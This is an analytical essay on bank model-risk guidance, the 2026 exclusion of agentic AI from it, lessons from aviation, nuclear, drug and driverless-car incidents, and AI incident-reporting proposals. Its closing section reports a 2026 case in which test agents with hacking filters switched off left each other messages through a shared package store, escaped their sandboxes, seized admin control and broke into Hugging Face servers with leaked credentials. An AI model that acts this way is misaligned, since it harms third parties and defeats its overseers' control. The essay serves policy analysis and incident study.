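JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default. The positions belonged to the London branch of its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. They were so large that other traders nicknamed one trader there the London Whale.

The office measured its risk with a model of value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. JPMorgan set the estimate so that losses should exceed it on about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the office's VaR went over its limit and helped push the whole bank over its limit too. At the end of that month the bank switched to a new VaR model, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders kept adding to their positions, which roughly tripled between January and March.

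JPMorgan's internal review, published in January 2013, found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, it gave a change of 4.8 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent. The mistake probably halved the model's measure of volatility and so lowered the VaR.

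SR 11-7 had covered nearly all of this nine months before the switch. It describes spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk" and calls for controls on code, competent developers and independent review. The person who built JPMorgan's model had never built a VaR model before and reported to the trading side of the office. The bank's reviewers knew about the manual spreadsheets and the limited back-testing, but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it. The office never finished doing so. The switch also fits the OCC's warning in 2000 about changes that evade risk limits. Its timing suggests evasion, but the motive is less clear because staff had started work on the new model in 2011 and believed the old one exaggerated the risk.

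Supervisors missed the problem too. JPMorgan told the OCC in January that the new model would cut the office's VaR by more than 40 per cent, and a Senate subcommittee later criticised the OCC for not asking why. The bank went back to the old model in May, and American and British regulators fined it $920 million in September 2013.

The traders' bets would have lost money even if the model had been correct. But a correct figure would have shown that the office was still over its limit, and someone would have had to decide whether to let it continue. The right standard already existed and the firm did not follow it, as also happened at Knight Capital a few months later. The case therefore supports enforcing SR 11-7 more than rewriting it.

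### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Fed and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance. The Fed calls it SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the Fed and OCC supervised, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion of assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that produce numerical estimates | Only "complex" ones; not simple arithmetic or most software that follows fixed rules |
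| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Independence | Detailed advice on reviewers' incentives, authority and separation from developers | Rigour matters more than the bank's organisation |
| Board of directors | Approves the policy and reviews it annually | No specific duties |
| Banks that do not comply | No statement about criticism | No "supervisory criticism" for non-compliance |
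| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation from the old guidance, and describes a model inventory as common practice. It adds a way to rank models by "materiality", which combines how much a bank relies on a model with the model's purpose. A bank can give little attention to a model it considers immaterial.

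The $30 billion threshold is new. SR 11-7 had none, though Orrick mentions an earlier figure of $1 billion, which seems to come from the FDIC's 2017 version. The agencies argue that smaller banks' ordinary controls are usually enough, but the new guidance can still apply to a small bank with many or complex models. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC called that change the first step in a wider review.

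Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, thinks the agencies narrowed the definition of a model to cover fewer systems and to reassure banks unsure whether their simpler tools counted. JPMorgan's VaR model ran on spreadsheets but would still count because it applied statistical theory. But the agencies dropped the warning about spreadsheets and the detailed advice on checking code. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that they also dropped the role of "model owner", the person or unit accountable for how a bank uses a model.

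The statement about criticism may change less than it seems to. It follows from the agencies' earlier rules on guidance, and the footnote citing those rules lets supervisors act against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of models. In 2000 the OCC said that relying on unvalidated models could be such a practice. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is worded more cautiously, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. An examiner can therefore still object to a dangerous model but has to explain the danger, not just point to a missing annual review. This protects banks from box-ticking, though it may also make examiners slower to object before a loss has occurred.

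### Why the agencies left out agents

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving", and gives no other reason. The agencies say that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on anything the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that score loan applications.

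SR 11-7 didn't clearly cover agents either. An agent that estimates the chance of fraud would have met the 2011 definition of a model because it produces a number, but an agent that answers customers or pays invoices mostly produces words and actions. Knight Capital's faulty program would also have fallen outside the definition, because it sent orders and produced no estimates. A footnote in SR 11-7 told banks to apply "a rigorous control process" to methods without a quantitative output. The 2026 footnote is similar but vaguer. For many agents, then, the agencies declined to write a detailed standard rather than removing an existing one.

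The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026, nearly eight months later. The Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC (2021) had already asked for comments in March 2021 on how financial institutions used AI and controlled its risks, but that was before banks had agents of the current kind.

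Commentators disagree about how much the exclusion matters. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that it leaves bankers to sort out the risks of agents themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework and that banks' other legal duties still apply. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, similarly argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

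The novelty of AI agents is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests. Examiners had already turned parts of SR 11-7 into a checklist, and one written for agents in early 2026 might have been out of date within months. But novelty is a weaker reason for leaving out the basics, because a bank can list its agents, name someone responsible for each one and limit what an untested agent may do, however the technology develops. SR 11-7 had already advised banks on models they could not properly validate, and the agencies could have extended that advice to agents in a paragraph.

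The evidence for regulatory capture is mixed. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which lobbies for retail banks, asked the government for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" to model risk. Six months later the agencies described their new guidance as risk-based and cited "industry feedback" as one reason for it. But the association had also asked them to clarify how existing guidance applied to banks that use AI, and they did little to clarify this for generative AI and agents. The general loosening therefore matches what the industry wanted more closely than the exclusion of agents does. The agencies also had evidence that small banks were overburdened, which makes the loosening for those banks look more like a correction.

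### Why an agent is harder to validate

Suppose a bank wants to show that an agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit for *p*, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

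Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To be as confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, it needs about 47,000 runs in total. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for some work, since an agent that made a million payments a year would get about 100 wrong.

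A bank can often run 30,000 tests of a program cheaply. But the calculation is valid only if the runs are independent of one another and resemble the agent's real work, and tests of agents often meet neither condition.

Suppose the bank tests its agent on 30,000 ordinary invoices without a failure. In real use, 1 per cent of the invoices ask the agent to change a supplier's bank details, and it handles 5 per cent of those wrongly. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 2,000, five times the limit the bank thought it had established. The same number of tests would almost certainly have revealed the problem if 1 per cent of them, or 300, had included such requests.

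Repetition causes a similar difficulty. If the 30,000 runs are 300 situations repeated 100 times each, and the agent nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, the bank learns little more than it would from 300 runs, and the limit is closer to 1 in 100.

Agents also change. A bank may give one access to a new database or ask it to approve refunds as well as invoices, and the vendor may replace the underlying language model. Each change can alter the failure rate, so the earlier runs are no longer strong evidence about the current system. Under SR 11-7, a bank was supposed to validate a model again after any material change. That is manageable for a mortgage model that changes once a year but much harder for an agent whose vendor updates it every few weeks.

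An agent's results are also harder to judge. A mortgage borrower either defaults or doesn't, so the bank can score thousands of predictions automatically. With an agent, someone may have to read its whole record of actions to decide whether it did anything wrong, and some mistakes appear only weeks later.

Testing can still find many faults before customers do. But a clean test record is weaker evidence for an agent than for an older model, so a bank needs to rely more on limits that hold even when the agent is wrong. These limits include a cap on each payment, human approval for changes to bank details, and a kill switch.

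### What American supervisors now say about agents

The OCC moved towards this approach on 4 November 2026, seven months after the exclusion. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The title is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general. The framework covers generative and agentic systems in particular because the April guidance leaves them out, as the OCC (2026) explains in a footnote. The OCC discloses that it prepared the document with AI and that a person edited and approved it.

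The framework has sixteen components, and its main principle is that controls could increase with the harm an agent might do. A bank may classify an agent by the consequences of failure, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The November framework therefore corrects a weakness in the April guidance, which generally excludes software that follows fixed rules.

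Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the OCC's framework. Before deploying an agent, a bank may write down what it is for, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person should review or suspend it. The framework distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" control, where a person approves an action before the agent takes it, from "human-on-the-loop" control, where a person watches and can intervene. It also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. It treats model risk management, the subject of the old SR 11-7 guidance, as a source of useful principles that banks may need to adapt for systems that change often and do not always give the same answer.

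SR 11-7, issued in 2011, repeatedly stated what banks "should" do, while the new framework mostly describes what they "may" or "could" do. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Formally, this makes it weaker than ordinary guidance, but banks can still learn from it what examiners may ask about.

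Questions about AI had already become part of routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October the questions were more specific. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI, whether they used agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the OCC's publication of a framework three weeks later.

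The OCC does not want to discourage banks from using agents. In a report on risks to banks, quoted in PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics*, it supported "responsible innovation" with agentic AI as a way to keep banks of all sizes competitive. An agency that promotes a technology it supervises may be slow to see its dangers, but a bank that refuses to use AI could also become less safe, for example if it defends itself against automated attacks by hand.

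In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79 per cent of American banks, published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In the same month, state attorneys general went further and asked Congress to act. Pape (2026) writes in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that they want Congress to move "the opposite way" from the federal agencies, which had spent the year placing agents outside their guidance.

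A separate dispute is about how readily examiners can object to what they find. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate banking committee's senior Democrat called on the agencies in October to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that the policies could hinder oversight of risks from AI. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank gives this warning some support, because supervisors there identified many problems but acted on them too slowly. Asking banks good questions about agents is of limited use if examiners cannot press those that give bad answers.

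### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other countries have included AI in their guidance on models, or proposed to. The British guidance, from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It uses much of SR 11-7's definition of a model but drops the condition that the output be a number, so a system that produces text or a recommendation can count. The authority also tells banks to consider similar controls for important software that follows fixed rules, which the American agencies mostly excluded. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

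In September 2025, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a new guideline that takes effect in May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning by name, and it covers insurers as well as banks. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk, and apply stricter controls to the riskier ones.

Singapore addresses agents most directly. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, and they explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would have to identify where they use AI and assess each use by its possible impact, complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

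None of these is a statute, so they differ from the United States mainly in what the guidance covers. All three authorities faced the same fast-changing technology and still set general requirements. That counts against the American agencies' reason for the exclusion, although it does not prove that the foreign approach works better. The Canadian guideline has not taken effect, and the British one is too recent for anyone to know whether it has prevented losses.

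European supervisors are also preparing for failures that validation does not catch. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks in October 2026 to improve their plans for recovering from disruption caused by AI. An executive at a large European bank told them that serious damage to banks and markets could come within six months.

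## What do aviation, nuclear power, medicines and driverless cars add?

In finance, new rules have tended to follow crashes. They were often based on proposals written years earlier, and many weakened once markets recovered. Finance may be a special case, because a boom makes so many people richer that few want restrictions. Aviation, nuclear power, medicines and driverless cars can test whether the same pattern holds where failures can kill people.

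### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They had left Los Angeles three minutes apart. The TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet, but controllers refused because the United flight was crossing at that height. The crew then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, and controllers agreed, but that also turned out to be 21,000 feet. Under the rules for clear weather, the pilots now had to see and avoid each other. About 18 minutes before the collision, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports from both crews giving the same height and expected time at the next reporting line, but no rule required a warning.

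Mid-air collisions were already common. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* reports 80 in the United States from 1950 to 1955, none between two large airliners. Air traffic had more than doubled since World War II, while funding for the agency that controlled it fell in the early 1950s.

Reform had also begun before the collision, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* shows. In February 1956 Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to plan for the jet age. Curtis's final report in May 1957 proposed an independent Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration) to manage civil and military traffic together. The White House planned to send Congress a bill in January 1959. Then Air Force jets collided with airliners over Las Vegas in April 1958 and over Maryland in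 May, killing 61 people. Members of Congress introduced bills the day after the Maryland collision, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

This fits Kingdon's theory, because a proposal was ready when the policy window opened. It fits Romano's complaint about haste less well, because although Congress moved fast in 1958, specialists had spent more than two years on the problem and had designed the proposal to address it. The 1958 collisions probably brought the act forward by months. The effect of the Grand Canyon collision is harder to isolate, since Curtis was already at work when it happened.

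Aviation regulators have also responded to accidents with rules that did not address the causes. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) cites the response to the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 as an example of a regulator changing its rules after an accident. On orders from Congress, the FAA raised the minimum experience for airline co-pilots from 190 flying hours to 1,500. But both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, so that rule could not have prevented the crash. Pilots' unions have defended it ever since. Other reforms after the crash, on fatigue and stall training, addressed the causes much better.

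### Independent investigators and near misses

Curtis wanted the new agency to investigate accidents as well as regulate, but Congress left investigation with a separate body. In 1967 it gave the job to the new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), within the Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress took the board out of the department, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. A regulator may be partly to blame for an accident and is badly placed to find that out.

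The NTSB publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. It reports that recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed. That figure leaves out recommendations still open and counts small and large changes equally. Even so, it suggests an investigator can have a lot of influence without the power to make rules.

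Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages, as the NTSB's *Lessons Learned and Lives Saved* explains. Lawyers can still use the facts investigators collect, but not the board's conclusions about the cause. This gives companies less reason to dispute those conclusions.

Near-miss reporting, unlike accident investigation, is meant to catch faults before a crash, but it too began after one. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA flight 514 misunderstood an instruction, descended too soon and hit a mountain near Dulles Airport outside Washington, killing 92 people. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to send a detailed warning to other airlines'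 pilots. Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting system, told the pilots' association AOPA for *Safety through confidentiality* that the airline, United, had reported the confusion to the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information".

The FAA opened a reporting scheme in 1975 but received no reports in six months, according to AOPA. The airline pilots' union argued that the agency that punishes pilots could not also collect reports of their mistakes, so NASA took over in April 1976. NASA's staff remove anything that could identify the person reporting. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

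NASA has now received more than 2.3 million reports, whereas the FAA received hardly any when it collected them itself. That contrast is good evidence that it matters who receives a report, although officials strengthened the immunity at about the same time, which probably helped too. Immunity can't be the only motive, since Connell says about 42 per cent of reports don't involve a broken rule. People choose what to report, so the totals don't measure how common a hazard is, and NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

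### The 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017. Boeing employees did much of the checking, because the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's staff to act on its behalf. Regulators around the world do this, since manufacturers know their products best and agencies have few engineers. But *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the arrangement had failed. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of these employees said they had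 experienced "undue pressure". Some knew of safety problems and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required it. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in ways that helped Boeing.

The committee's staff called this regulatory capture. Their evidence included company records and a survey in which 56 per cent of FAA certification staff saw too much outside influence on the agency. Critics have had weaker evidence in most of the financial cases. But Congress had pressed the FAA for years to delegate more, most recently in a law that President Trump signed about three weeks before the first crash. Some of the shift towards Boeing was therefore open policy, and legislators shared responsibility for it.

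In 2019 the FAA took back the final safety check of each new MAX from Boeing. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each new manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with these employees. The FAA returned part of the final checks to Boeing in September 2025, less than two years after a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The case resembles Knight Capital's, where the rule let a firm certify its own controls and no outsider tested them.

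### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut the flow of cooling water. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake with the same kind of valve 18 months earlier and recovered in time, but, as with TWA flight 514, the warning never reached the people who needed it.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued new requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency plans that matched the accident's causes well. The industry also set up its own policing body. Ortega credits the accident with two larger changes as well: at least two NRC inspectors working permanently at every plant, and a method that calculates the probability of each kind of failure. The NRC had already begun placing resident inspectors at plants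 in 1978 and had used the probability method in a study published in 1975, but the accident gave it a reason to use both widely.

Reactor costs had been rising for years before the NRC introduced the new rules that critics say made reactors unaffordable. The analyst Charles Komanoff found in 1981 that the real cost of building a given amount of nuclear capacity had more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. The new rules did add costs, because builders had to change designs halfway through construction and delays were expensive when interest rates were high. The response to this accident therefore didn't start the rise in costs, though earlier safety rules caused some of it.

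*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) tries to separate the causes of rising construction costs. It attributes more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers, and only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings to safety regulation. Safety rules can also raise soft costs, for example by requiring more inspection and rework, so the split between regulation and other causes is rough.

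The benefits are also hard to measure. No American plant has had a comparable accident since, and American reactors went from running at about 56 per cent of capacity in 1980 to 88 per cent in 2000, but better management also contributed. But utilities burned coal in place of some of the reactors they cancelled, and coal smoke kills people every year. The response probably went too far for half-built plants and did good at those already running. The NRC seems to have seen a problem, because in 1985 it adopted a rule that most new requirements for existing plants must improve safety substantially and by enough to justify the cost.

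### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 an American company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had not tested the medicine for safety, and the law did not require it to. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the bottles only because the company had labelled them "elixir", which implied that they contained alcohol when they did not.

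Congress had been arguing over a new drug law since 1933. The deaths led it to pass the bill in June 1938 and to add a requirement that companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Earlier versions had lacked that requirement, which addressed exactly what had gone wrong.

The 1962 drug law was less closely tied to the failure that preceded it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years. By June 1962 a Senate committee had removed most of what he wanted. In July the *Washington Post* reported that an official, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a much stronger bill that October without a dissenting vote, but it did not include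 the price controls.

The main new requirement was that companies prove a drug works. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had blocked it under the 1938 safety rules. The scandal had instead exposed weak rules on trials, which let the manufacturer send the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors as an "experiment". Congress tightened those rules and required patients' consent.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law did more harm than good, because the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half. But the fall had started before 1962, and drug research also became less productive in Britain, though the decline there was smaller. Reviewers also found that about 1,050 of some 3,400 older products did not work as claimed. The law probably delayed useful drugs. Congress responded in 1992 by letting the agency charge companies fees to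 pay for more reviewers, which shortened the wait without dropping the requirement for proof.

### Driverless cars

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The employee who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone.

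Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days later. Congress was then considering a bill to allow many more driverless cars on the road and limit state regulation of them. The House had passed its version without dissent in 2017, but the Senate's version stalled in 2018, partly over safety. The first major incident may therefore have helped block a looser law without producing a stricter one.

The main federal response came in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving, with serious ones due within a day of the company learning about them. The agency used its existing power to demand information, so it didn't need a new statute or public comment. The reports do not include miles driven, so they cannot be used to compare companies' crash rates. In 2025 the agency extended the deadline to five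 days and stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes.

California's response to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was much harsher. On 2 October 2023, another driver's car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. State officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging, and suspended its permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise said it had played them the full video. A law firm it hired found that a poor internet connection may have disrupted the video and that staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to the federal agency, and General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024. The state's power to withdraw a permit in a day and the duty to report truthfully affected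 Cruise more than any statute written for driverless cars.

The United States still had no such federal statute at the start of 2026, although Waymo, Cruise's main rival, was carrying paying passengers in several cities. Federal investigators were examining Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses. A California law that took effect in July lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

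### What the lasting responses share

All these industries except driverless cars had old proposals and sudden disasters, so that part of the pattern from finance seems general. The later weakening of regulation is less general, because the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and the separation of accident investigators from regulators have lasted half a century or more, and the main changes to them were corrections.

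The stronger arrangements probably work partly because delay favours them. A drug company can't sell a new drug until it has produced the evidence, whereas a bank can keep paying risky bonuses until six agencies agree on a rule. The industry probably also has something to gain. Every airline benefits from preventing crashes, because a crash frightens all airlines' passengers, and a pilot who reports a near miss may avoid a penalty. The NTSB and NASA also place little burden on companies, because neither can give them orders. The weakest arrangements relied on a company to report its own problems when nobody else could check, as the FAA did with Boeing.

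These traits partly reflect hindsight, since well-known successes are easier to find than similar schemes that failed. Deaths in a crash are also easier to attribute than losses in a financial crisis, and that difference may explain as much as the design of the rules does.

### An incident regime for AI

Several researchers want to copy these systems for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology and describes those on domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic".

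Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes one of the most detailed proposals. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. Suppose a developer claims that its system cannot help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, then finds someone using it to plan an attack on a substation. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the attack had failed. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the system and its records, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

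This definition covers near misses, and it makes developers decide what counts before they are under pressure. The deadline is realistic, since American nuclear plants must report events within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. But a developer could have less to report if it claimed less. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case in advance and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. How much evidence "weakens" a claim remains undecided.

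The proposal also covers only systems that the public can use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. Leaving out internal use looks like the proposal's largest gap, and Ortega accepts that developers could write cases for it too.

Ortega's agency would receive reports, investigate them and impose changes. Aviation divides those jobs among NASA, the NTSB and the FAA, and the FAA's failed scheme of 1975 shows why. The NRC combines all three, but its inspectors inside every plant may notice what an operator leaves out of its reports. An AI agency with all three jobs would probably need its own inspectors or a separate confidential reporting channel for developers' employees. Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in aviation,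 because so few companies build frontier models that a detailed report might reveal which one it came from.

Liability raises a similar conflict. Kierans and colleagues want developers to document their risks thoroughly, and argue that this would reduce a careful company's liability. But a company that expects its documents to become evidence may write less down. The American compromise in aviation, which lets courts see the facts but not the investigator's conclusions, seems worth copying.

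### Which AI incidents would trigger a response?

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of thresholds on ten real or alleged incidents. Their framework is a sequence of eight questions, including whether AI was a cause, whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm was and whether it crossed borders. A few events, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a developer's loss of control, trigger escalation before any harm occurs. Using the framework, they escalated five of the ten incidents for international coordination, marked two for a lower-level alert and discarded three.

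They also compared the framework with existing law and found several weaknesses in the law. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, stolen weights count as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The developer may see the theft but not the damage, which happens elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act also mostly applies to incidents only after harm occurs. Both laws judge incidents one at a time, so they can miss thousands of small harms with one cause. EU rules already require financial firms to count related computer failures together, and set measurable thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption longer than 24 hours.

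Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule requiring escalation after any such harm would be permanently triggered. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate of such harms and escalating when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would need to measure the same things in the same way, which they do not yet do.

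The criticisms of the two laws are more convincing than the test of the framework. The framework's designers chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They report that two cases crossed the severity threshold only when they grouped small harms across categories, so those escalations depended partly on judgement.

One of the discarded cases is also troubling because it involves the same kind of failure that led to NASA's reporting system, a warning that stayed inside one company. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework excluded the case at its first question because AI had not caused the attack.

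## What were the first serious failures of AI agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. This was the first agent failure to draw wide political attention. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents getting around their restrictions as early as May, but here too the warnings stayed inside the company.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But the agents could all install software from a shared internal package store, which was connected to the internet.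 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used the store to leave each other messages and to escape their sandboxes.

### From May to August

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

- 8 May. During training, an agent that needed files from the internet tried to get online through the package store. It failed.
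- 12–13 May. Another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own.
- 26 May. Agents reached the internet through the store. Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the internet access. In unrelated training runs, agents used Hugging Face login tokens that were publicly visible online.
- 26–27 June. Agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to the test and the message board. They decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
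- 4–7 July. The agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests.
- 8–10 July. Agents set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset.
- 11–13 July. Agents used flaws in the way Hugging Face processes datasets to run commands on its servers. Within 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.
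- 16 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said it had reported it to law enforcement. It knew that the attacker was an AI system but not whose.
- 17 July. OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July. An alert led OpenAI to agents that had taken over one of its own research clusters.
- 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them. Both companies then saw that they were probably investigating the same attack.
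- 21 July. OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

In that admission, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That claim is true of the attack on its own network, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the agents and told the public. OpenAI later conceded in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The alert of 27 June is the clearest example, because staff had correctly identified the cause two weeks before the intrusion. As with the error emails at Knight Capital, nobody with the authority to stop the system acted on the information.

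### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. They altered one private repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached a released product.

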